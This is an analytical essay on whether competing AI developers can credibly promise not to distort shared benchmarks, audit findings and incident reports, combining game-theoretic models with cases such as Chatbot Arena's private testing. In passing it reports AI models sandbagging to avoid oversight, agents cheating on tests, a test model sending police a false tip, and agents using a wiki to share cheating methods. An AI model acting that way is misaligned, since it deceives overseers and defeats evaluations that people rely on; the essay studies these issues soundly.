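# Can Competing AI Developers Credibly Commit Not to Manipulate Shared Evaluations and Incident Records?

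## What would rival developers be promising, and to whom?

Companies that build advanced AI models compete partly through test scores, auditors' findings and incident reports that other people rely on. In early 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues, who never saw the private scores, found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let Meta and a few other developers publish only their best scores.

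Every number in such a case can be accurate, but anyone who takes the published score for the result of a single attempt, including a customer or government acting on it, will still overestimate the model. Every developer would like its rivals to give up the practice. Whether they could all credibly promise to do so depends first on exactly what the promise would cover.

### Three kinds of shared record

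A shared record is a benchmark result, audit finding or incident report that people outside the developer rely on. Different people write and keep each kind, so a developer that wanted to interfere with them would have to do so in different places.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. Universities, non-profit groups and companies write benchmarks, but developers often test their own models and publish the scores. Other benchmarks have a custodian, meaning a party other than the tested developers that holds the questions, runs the test or keeps the results. The organisers of Chatbot Arena are one example. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists researchers, engineers, buyers choosing a model, operators, regulators and journalists among the people who use the scores. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act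 requires high-risk systems to be tested for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before they can go on the market.

Few of these readers can check one report against another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and 96.5% of the model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders provided 16.6% of those settings and the developers provided 0.0%.

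An audit finding comes from an outside assessor who tests a model or examines how the company handles its risks. This is often METR, a non-profit that tests how much advanced models can do on their own. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. The auditor writes the finding, but the developer keeps much of the evidence behind it. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Governments and customers read that text as an independent opinion. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, sees more but still depends on the developer.

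An incident report describes an event in which an AI system did harm or overstepped its limits. The developer is usually the first to know, and sometimes the only one, because the evidence is in its own logs. In *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, The Straits Times reported Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's remarks from October 2026. He said that information about the safety of the most advanced models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. That same month, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with channels for sharing incident reports. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) lists evaluators, standards bodies, insurers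 and courts among those who could use the resulting record.

### Forms of manipulation

Manipulation, or tampering, means making a shared record misleading. A company can do this by altering, omitting, selecting or delaying entries, by training a model on the test, or by influencing whoever keeps the record. The examples in the table are hypothetical, though some resemble documented cases.

| Form | Benchmark result | Audit finding | Incident report |
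|---|---|---|---|
| Altering | Publishing a higher score than the test gave | Editing logs before the auditor sees them | Changing the date on which staff noticed the event |
| Omitting | Leaving out that the model had several attempts at each question | Keeping a known weakness from the auditor | Filing no report on an event that the rules cover |
| Selecting | Testing many versions and publishing the best score | Commissioning several audits and releasing the kindest | Reporting minor events and holding back embarrassing ones |
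| Delaying | Sitting on a poor score until after the launch | Approving the auditor's text only once the model is on sale | Telling the victim weeks after finding out |
| Contaminating | Training the model on the test questions | Training it on tasks from the auditor's last visit | Training it to avoid the monitor's alarms, so that fewer events reach the record |
| Influencing the custodian or auditor | Paying for a benchmark in return for an early look at the questions | Making future access depend on a friendly report | Pressing the keeper of the record to reclassify an event |

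Contamination, in the strict sense, is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it will do on new problems. A milder form, which is harder to call cheating, is training a model on examples that closely resemble the test items. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-Bench, a test of programming skill.

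A well-known case of influence over a custodian involves FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI assembled. OpenAI paid for the set and then advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept their partnership secret until the o3 release and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Their account contains no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check, and at first they did not know the agreement existed.

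### What the promise should forbid

Deliberate falsification is the clear case, in which a company publishes an entry it knows is false. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding the rest, so the record as a whole can mislead even if every published entry is true. Honest error covers entries that nobody at the company knows are wrong or missing.

Real cases can fall between these. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun said on leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his statement is weak evidence about the details. If he is right, each score may still be the true score of some model.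 The practice would then break a promise to name the exact version behind every score, but not a promise never to publish a false number.

A promise also cannot treat every wrong entry as a breach. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warned that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) already cause trouble for evaluators by cheating on tests. In its logs, NIST found models looking up walkthroughs of cybersecurity exercises online and adding code only to pass a particular test. A developer that publishes a score without noticing such cheating has made a mistake. If it later finds the cheating in the logs and leaves the score up, it has done something worse, so the promise also needs a duty to correct known errors.

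Judging a late report also depends on when the developer knew of the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. By Hoefer's dates, most of that time passed before the company knew. Under a rule that starts the clock at discovery, little of the delay would count against Anthropic. Such a rule would also reward companies for not looking, which is a reason to set a separate standard for how closely developers monitor their tests.

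Some interference with a record is legitimate. Redaction, the removal of information from an evaluator's report at the developer's request, can protect trade secrets or security details. METR's public report on GPT-5 omitted some details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions or tone. Readers cannot verify this, but a rule against all redaction would probably reduce auditors' access considerably.

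Branford and Kraft consider widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove, which is a reason to define the promise by acts rather than motives. A promise to publish every score a company obtains on a leaderboard, which is close to what Singh and colleagues recommend, leaves much less room for a long dispute about what somebody intended than a promise "not to mislead" does.

### Two directions of incentive

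A developer wants its model to score high on tests of ability, such as mathematics or programming. It would prefer a low score on tests of danger, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because a high score may lead to restrictions and a delayed launch. It wants few recorded incidents for much the same reason.

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below true ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as something the model itself does, underperforming to hide what it can do, often to avoid further oversight. A developer could produce the same low score by training a model to fail a certain kind of question, or by testing it with poor tools and too little time. Companies can promise each other outright not to do these things. But a company may not notice when its model sandbags on its own, so the most it can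 promise there is to look for sandbagging and report what it finds.

A developer can be tempted both to overstate and to understate a model's performance on the same test, because skill at long software tasks attracts customers but also worries people concerned about losing control of the model. When METR assessed GPT-5 for that danger, it checked for distortion in both directions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Part of METR's confidence came from OpenAI's own answers to the checklist.

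A safeguard against one kind of distortion may do nothing about the other. A held-out test set, whose questions the custodian keeps secret from the developers, prevents a model from memorising the answers. The model can still sandbag by deliberately failing questions it has never seen.

Incident counts are even harder to interpret. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than a company that barely looks, so a low count may mean either that the models are safe or that the company did little searching. Hoefer notes that frank reports also carry legal risk, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to establish what a company knew and when.

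### From an announcement to a commitment

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI said it would begin regularly publishing reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. This announcement states an intention. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or could not break it at all. Even if OpenAI is sincere, an outsider still has to ask what it would do when a truthful report would spoil a launch.

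A usable promise therefore needs a defined forbidden act, a way to detect it and a consequence. The episode behind OpenAI's announcement shows why the definition matters. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks. OpenAI officials knew of this for weeks but spoke about it publicly only after a Reuters report. The company then said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It added that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such things, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). The claim serves OpenAI's interests, but if it is right, the company's silence broke no agreed rule. OpenAI's new policy narrows the gap by covering unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous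 coordination between AI systems, whether or not anyone suffered harm, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026).

Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki and tied them to OpenAI partly through the agents' user names and partly through server logs that pointed to a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. They could do this because the agents had written on the open internet. A discarded benchmark run, or an incident inside a company's own network, would leave no evidence that outside researchers could find.

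Commitments often specify no consequence for breaking them. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The news reports relayed in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mention no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for failing to report. Both may still be added, because the task force has since put an official in charge of designing the reporting process.

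### Why rivals would want the promise, and why they would break it

Each developer would be promising not to tamper with the records, both to its rivals and to the customers, governments and members of the public who want to know whether they can use them. The rivals also need to know whether they would be foolish to keep their own promises.

Rivals share an interest in records that people trust. If buyers assume that every developer inflates its scores, they will discount the honest scores too, and the company with the better model will have no way to show it. Agreements between the companies would also need trustworthy records. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, The Standard reported. A company is unlikely to hold back for long based on a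 rival's test results if it suspects the rival of editing them. OpenAI wrote that decisions about the future of AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

But each developer has a private incentive to manipulate the record. A developer that secretly makes its own entries look better keeps all the resulting sales and prestige, while every company in the record shares the damage to the record's reputation. It gains most when the others stay honest, because readers then still trust the entries.

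## When is a promise not to tamper worth believing?

One way to test a promise not to tamper is with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model with two developers is enough to work out how likely discovery has to be, and how much a company has to care about its future, before honesty is in its interest. The payoffs below are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

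### One round

Suppose two developers each publish one set of results and then never deal with each other or with their readers again. If both are honest, readers trust the record and each developer earns h = 5 units of profit. A developer that tampers while its rival stays honest earns an extra g = 2, for a total of 7. If both tamper, readers stop trusting the record and each developer earns p = 2. An honest developer whose rival tampers earns the least, say 1. The table gives a developer's own payoff in each case.

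| | Rival is honest | Rival tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest | 5 | 1 |
| Developer tampers | 7 | 2 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by tampering, whatever its rival does: 7 instead of 5 if the rival is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival tampers. The rival faces the same choice, so both tamper and get 2, although both would have gotten 5 if they had been honest. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change this, because there is no penalty for breaking them.

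Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, used a game of this form in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to ask whether competing AI companies would spend enough on safety. They found five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the other side will cooperate, a large gain when both do, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large loss when nobody cooperates. In the game in the table, cooperation requires changing the payoffs, because even a developer certain of its rival's honesty would earn more by tampering.

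### Many rounds

Developers publish new results with each new model, so a company that tampers today risks its later profits. Askell and colleagues note that problems of this kind are generally easier to solve when they recur than when they arise only once, because players can build trust early and retaliate against a rival that betrays it.

Each release counts as one round. Both developers stay honest until somebody discovers tampering, after which trust ends permanently and each earns p in every later round. The detection probability q is the chance that others discover a given act of tampering and attribute it to the right company. Developers weight the next round's profit by δ, which lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a unit of profit counts for 0.9 today if earned in the next round and 0.81 if earned in the round after that.

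A developer that tampers once gains g at once. With probability q, it then loses h − p in every later round. Those losses are worth δ(h − p) + δ²(h − p) and so on, which adds up to δ(h − p) / (1 − δ). Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × δ(h − p) / (1 − δ) ≥ g

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition for honesty:

**δ ≥ g / (g + q(h − p))**

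It is enough to check whether a developer would gain from tampering once. The choice is the same in every round where trust still holds, so if tampering once brings no gain, tampering repeatedly doesn't either. The punishment also needs no outside enforcer, because a developer that expects its rival to tamper does best by tampering too.

With g = 2 and h − p = 3, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.40, if tampering is always detected. A developer would then keep its word even if it cared only 40% as much about the next round as about this one. If outsiders catch only one act in ten, the threshold rises to 2/2.3, or about 0.87, and the promise is believable only from a patient company.

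The size of the temptation also matters. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open themselves to scrutiny step by step, so that a company gains little by cheating at any one step. In the model, cutting g from 2 to 0.5 lowers the threshold at q = 0.1 from 0.87 to about 0.63. The stepwise approach works only if a small act of tampering still puts the whole relationship at risk. If the punishment shrinks in proportion to the offence, the threshold does not change.

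### False accusations

So far we have assumed that only developers who tamper lose trust. But an outsider can mistake an innocent overlap in training data for contamination, or an honest reporting error for a deliberate one. Let f be the chance that a false accusation destroys trust in a round when the developer was honest, and let q now be the total chance that trust collapses in a round when it tampered.

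Errors weaken the promise in two ways. Tampering now raises the chance of collapse only from f to q, so the deterrent depends on the difference between them. Honesty is also worth less than before, because a mistake will sooner or later end the good times anyway. Trust survives an honest round with probability 1 − f, which makes the future stake (h − p) / (1 − δ(1 − f)). Honesty then pays if

δ(q − f)(h − p) / (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ g

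which rearranges to

**δ ≥ g / ((q − f)(h − p) + g(1 − f))**

An arrangement that rarely catches anyone can work only if it makes very few false accusations. At q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the threshold is 2/2.05, or about 0.98. At f = 0.06 it reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. If detection is certain, a 5% rate of false accusations raises the threshold only from 0.40 to 0.42.

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models firms that agree to restrict their output to keep prices high. Cartels harm customers while honest AI records would serve them, but both depend on each member resisting a private temptation. The firms cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which drops both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. If the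 market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

In this model nobody ever cheats, and every firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but the firms still carry out the punishment. As Green and Porter explain, if the firms ignored low prices, restraint would no longer be in each one's interest and the agreement would collapse. Something similar may hold for AI records. If the companies excuse every suspicious score because it was probably an accident, deliberate tampering that looks like an accident will go unpunished. A breakdown of trust would also be poor evidence that anyone had tampered.

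Punishment need not be permanent. Green and Porter contrast their temporary price wars with an earlier model by James Friedman, in which firms that suspect cheating never cooperate again. In one of their examples, a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Temporary distrust can also deter the two developers from tampering. If δ is 0.95 and there are no false accusations, nine rounds are enough at q = 0.1, and one round is enough at q = 1. A temporary punishment is always milder than a permanent one, so it cannot deter tampering that permanent distrust would not deter, but it makes mistakes much less damaging. Askell and colleagues also see strategic value in some forgiveness, which can stop an error or a misreading from setting off escalating distrust.

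AI developers may be better placed than the cartel in one respect. The cartel's members could not single out a suspect, so they all suffered in a price war. Anyone who traces a doctored score to one company can punish that company without hurting its honest rivals.

### A race that may end

A developer could care a lot about its future and still doubt there will be another round. A company might pull so far ahead that its rivals' opinion no longer matters to it, or a competitor might buy it. The weight δ has to include this doubt. If a company values next round's profits at 0.95 of today's but sees only an 80% chance that the contest will continue, δ = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

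A company with δ = 0.76 falls short of the 0.87 threshold when the detection probability q is 0.1, but easily exceeds the 0.40 threshold when q = 1. Without false accusations, q must be at least 21% for honesty to be this company's better choice.

A fixed end date would do more damage to a promise not to tamper than a constant risk that the arrangement will end. If both developers know which round is last, neither can lose future cooperation by tampering in it, so both tamper. They then have no future honesty to protect in the round before, so they tamper there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

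People disagree about how close the AI industry is to such an ending. Askell and colleagues allow that development may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, but they also warn that very rapid progress could make it more like a single round. In the model, a company's incentives depend on how close it believes the ending is. A developer that expects its next system to settle the contest has little reason to protect its reputation, and this is probably also when outsiders would most want an accurate record of what the system can do.

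### Binding oneself in advance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. One of his examples is a corporation's legal right to be sued. Few partners would lend money to a company that nobody could sue, or sign a contract with it, because it could break its promises without legal penalty. Being open to lawsuits lets a company make promises that others have reason to believe.

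A developer could do the same with a deposit. Suppose it hands a sum B to a custodian and loses it if an agreed procedure finds that it tampered. An honest developer forfeits the deposit with probability f, because of mistakes, and a tampering developer forfeits it with probability q. Tampering therefore adds (q − f)B to the expected loss, and the deposit deters by itself if

**(q − f)B ≥ g**

This condition doesn't depend on δ or the value of future trust, so the deposit works as well in the last round as in an early one, as long as the custodian settles the matter promptly. The table compares the deposit with the threat of lost trust, again with g = 2 and h − p = 3.

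| Detection probability q | False accusations f | Lowest δ at which lost trust deters | Lowest deposit B that deters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.87 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 40 |

A deposit of 40 units is eight times the 5 units an honest developer earns in a round. At a 5% false accusation rate, the developer would expect to forfeit 2 units per round. It might still join, since the remaining 3 units are more than the 2 it would earn if trust collapsed, but the margin is thin and ignores the cost of tying up the money. Deposits look practical where detection is already good, but they become more expensive as detection gets worse.

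The two deterrents can be combined. At δ = 0.76 and q = 0.1, with no false accusations, the expected loss from damaged trust is 0.95, a little under half of the temptation. The deposit then has to cover only the remaining 1.05, so B must be 10.5 instead of the 20 needed with a deposit alone. A fine has the same effect if the developer cannot escape paying it. In either case, whoever judges the breach should not profit from a guilty verdict. A rival that received the forfeited money would have a reason to make accusations, and f would rise.

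*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether companies would accept such penalties voluntarily, and whether it would help if only some did. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have earned more. The model is about safety precautions, not records. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 race towards a large prize over about 100 rounds. Skipping precautions saves money and makes a developer faster (1.5 times as fast in the main runs), but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

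The severity of the problem depends on the probability of disaster. At that speed, if the probability is above about 78%, developers take precautions without pressure. Below about 33%, skipping them is better for both the developers and the group. Between those values, the group would do better with precautions, but individual developers skip them.

Han and colleagues then let each developer pledge to take precautions, on condition that the other pledges too. If a developer breaks its pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A developer that never pledged faces no penalty, whatever it does. The population can include developers that pledge and comply, pledge and cheat, or don't pledge and act either safely or unsafely. When developers police each other, it can also include some that pledge, comply and punish cheats at some loss to themselves.

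The voluntary system did well across the whole range of risks. Where the risk was low, companies that openly declined to pledge came to dominate. In the lower part of the problem range, companies that complied and punished cheats dominated, and at higher risks safe companies prevailed even without pledging. Penalising everyone who skipped precautions, whether or not they had pledged, suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group. The results were weaker when punishment was inefficient, and some companies that pledged and then cheated survived if punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed them. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results to punishment by the other developer, and halving the institution's penalty weakened the effect in the problem range.

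The argument for letting companies stay out does not carry over to shared records. It assumes that skipping precautions is sometimes good for everyone, and it is hard to think of a case where tampering with a benchmark would be. The sorting effect does carry over, because a company's refusal to accept a pledge with penalties is evidence of how far to trust its entries. The model covers only the easy case, in which every broken pledge is detected and no company is falsely accused (q = 1 and f = 0 in the terms above). It therefore supports penalties that companies accept in advance, but does not show that they would work where tampering is hard to see.

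### Why silence does not expose a tamperer

Readers might be able to deter some tampering without investigating, by treating silence as bad news. Suppose three developers have true scores of 80, 60 and 40 on a test, and readers know the scores but not whose they are. If nobody publishes, readers assume an average of 60 for each, so the developer with 80 gains by publishing. Readers then put the other two at 50, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. Readers can then infer that the last developer scored 40, even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it as a compelling and intuitive argument that voluntary disclosure leads to full disclosure.

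Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If buyers can tell that he is holding something back, they assume the worst about it, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman reached essentially the same result in work on warranties. If the argument applied to AI developers, they would gain nothing from selective disclosure.

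The argument depends on demanding conditions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two: the seller always has the information and the market knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. Incident reports don't meet the first condition, because a company that barely searches its logs may have nothing to disclose. A company can also stay silent when it does not know what its audience wants to hear, which is the main subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. A developer with a high score on a test of autonomous hacking is in roughly that position when both customers and regulators will see the score.

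Milgrom also assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and this assumption is weak for benchmarks. He suggests dropping it by making the number of pieces of data uncertain, but does not pursue the idea. Readers of a leaderboard usually do not know how many scores exist, and a missing score arouses suspicion only if they know that it should exist. Nobody noticed that the scores of Meta's 27 private versions were missing from Chatbot Arena, because the public did not know how many versions there were.

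Unreported attempts can greatly increase the chance of having a high score to publish. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a certain high score by luck in each run, it has about a 75% chance of reaching it at least once in 27 independent runs. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) analyses a sender who can hide attempts like these, and who can prove that each published result is real but not that every result has been published.

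*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) works out when hidden tests do harm. In the model, a sender commits to one public test and can then run more tests privately and publish whichever results it likes. The audience does not know how many extra tests the sender can run. In the main example, the audience takes action 0 if it thinks the chance of a good state is below one third, action 3 if above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the audience to take the highest-numbered action possible.

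In the AI case, the good state is a capable model and the action is the number of licences a customer buys. After the public test, the customer thinks there is an even chance that the model is capable, and buys two licences. The developer then privately runs a decisive test and publishes the result only if it is favourable. A trusting customer buys three licences if the model is capable and still buys two if it is not. Real customers will expect this and become suspicious when no result is published. But an honest developer that ran no further test also has no result to publish, and it cannot show that it is not hiding a failure.

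Dai and colleagues show that a sender can do worse than it would if it could commit to running no more tests. This always happens when the audience is uncertain enough about how many tests are possible and the sender could gain from publishing selectively after its best public test. Being unable to commit then hurts the developer as well as its readers. The harm disappears when the audience knows the maximum number of tests. A sender that could have run at most five extra tests can prove it is hiding nothing by publishing five results, even uninformative ones. If the audience is nearly certain of the number, the sender can still do nearly as well as with full commitment.

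A benchmark rule could therefore set a known limit on the number of runs or require a complete list of them. Either would restore much of the pressure to disclose that readers' suspicion creates in Milgrom's model. Lou studies a weaker requirement, under which a sender that publishes one result must also publish every earlier one. A developer could then not publish a lucky success while hiding the failures before it, but it could still stop after the success or hide later runs.

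Even when a company publishes more results, readers still need to know how many evaluations it ran. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) points out that, in a similar model, an unexpected disclosure can change what the audience believes about how many experiments the sender ran, and hence about what it may be hiding. If a company unexpectedly releases an extra score, readers may wonder how many others it has.

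The drug industry shows that a duty to publish is not enough to ensure that companies disclose their results on time. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which only about 41% met the one-year deadline. They also mention that Merck delayed releasing data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Regulators at least knew that most such trials existed, whereas finding the private runs of an AI model would require access to a company's logs or some form of checking by rivals.

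### Companies are not single players

The main objection to all of this is that a company is not one player with fixed payoffs. The people who choose which score to publish may earn a bonus for a successful launch and move to a competitor before anyone finds out, so their personal δ can be far below the company's. Payoffs also change. The value of a high score might double in the month before a company raises money, and a new product could make an old reputation almost worthless. Green and Porter's model requires an industry that is stable over time and in which firms have an accurate idea of one another's costs, which is a poor description of AI development.

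Askell and colleagues raise several of these difficulties with their own analysis. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company can break an agreement without intending to, and the other side may be unable to tell whether it did. They also do not believe companies care only about profit, since many of the people who run, invest in and work at them care about the effects of what they build. They treat the profit-seeking company as a kind of worst case, and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if people act on it.

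The objection makes the exact thresholds unreliable, so we can't predict that a company with δ = 0.86 will cheat and one with δ = 0.88 will not. The threat of permanent distrust is also weaker than the algebra implies, because new managers can apologise for their predecessors, and customers who need the product have good reason to accept the apology.

The comparison between good and poor detection holds up much better. Suppose the value of trust, h − p, is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction for the company with δ = 0.76. If every act of tampering is caught (q = 1), the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.57, so the company does better by staying honest across the whole range. If only one act in ten is caught (q = 0.1), the threshold lies between 0.77 and 0.93, so the company does better by tampering, though only just at the lower end. Moving from q = 1 to q = 0.1 therefore reverses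 the result even if the estimate of h − p is off by a factor of two.

Forfeiting a company's deposit does not penalize a manager who has already left, so a promise is more believable if the people who approve a result also have something of their own at stake. Secrets are also harder to keep when many people know them. If twelve employees know about an act of tampering and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%, just above the 21% detection probability that the company with δ = 0.76 needs. Real employees do not decide independently, and a company can frighten or pay them into silence, so the threat of a leak usefully raises the detection probability only where staff can speak without ruining themselves.

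## How have shared benchmarks been distorted so far?

In most documented cases of benchmark distortion, the published numbers were probably true. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, because its operators release part of their data and outsiders can enter their own models.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calls each comparison a battle and turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports players. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

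P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so readers can compare two models that voters never compared directly. The method assumes that each model's head-to-head comparisons are an unbiased sample.

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The public data left out private models, so to find those, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. This can go wrong because models sometimes misidentify themselves, as when several experimental models belonging to the site's own operators identified themselves as ChatGPT.

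By this count, Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. The three months included the run-up to Llama 4's release, so the count doesn't show that Meta usually tests more versions than its rivals.

### How much of the best score is luck

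Suppose a company submits N identical copies of one model. Their scores will differ, because different visitors ask different questions and vote differently. If the scores follow a bell curve around a true value μ with standard deviation σ, the highest of them will on average be

μ + e(N) × σ

where e(N) is the average highest value in N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten copies will score about 31 points above the true value on average, and the best of 27 about 40.

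Publishing only the best of several scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A's model has a true score of 1,200, company B's has 1,220, and measured scores have a standard deviation of 20. If each company submits one copy, A ranks higher about 24% of the time. If A submits ten copies and publishes the best score, while B still submits one, this rises to about 68%.

Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect with variants that averaged 1,200 points. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. These figures are inconsistent, since the formula above gives a standard deviation of about 65 for the first and about 27 for the second.

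LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with real scores on its site. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard deviation (σ) of about 5. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about σ, as the table of average gains shows.

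| Copies tested | σ = 5 | σ = 20 | σ = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 37 |
| 10 | 8 | 31 | 100 |
| 27 | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| 50 | 11 | 45 | 146 |

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, to the live site without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score's standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

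LMArena answered that the two intervals overlap, so the difference was within the expected noise. This is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger argument is that the effect shrinks as votes accumulate, since quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard deviation.

Companies do not normally submit identical copies, though. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and that any large gain has to come from a better model.

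To separate the two parts of the gain, suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 16 and the voting noise has one of 12. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 20, since 16² + 12² = 20². The best of ten will still score about 31 points above average. About 20 of those points (16²/20², or 64%) reflect a version that visitors prefer, and the other 11 are luck.

New votes after the launch will correct a score inflated by luck, but how quickly depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the lucky excess remains. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess at once. Meanwhile, the company can use the early score in its launch publicity, when most people are paying attention.

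### Practice questions for some

Developers also receive questions that visitors ask their models, so each extra battle gives them more data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

Private variants were one reason for the inequality. Another was that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On the busiest day in the sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, whereas the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

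LMArena disputes the figures, saying that the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. LMArena also says that it showed the best models more often, whichever company had made them, to improve its users' experience.

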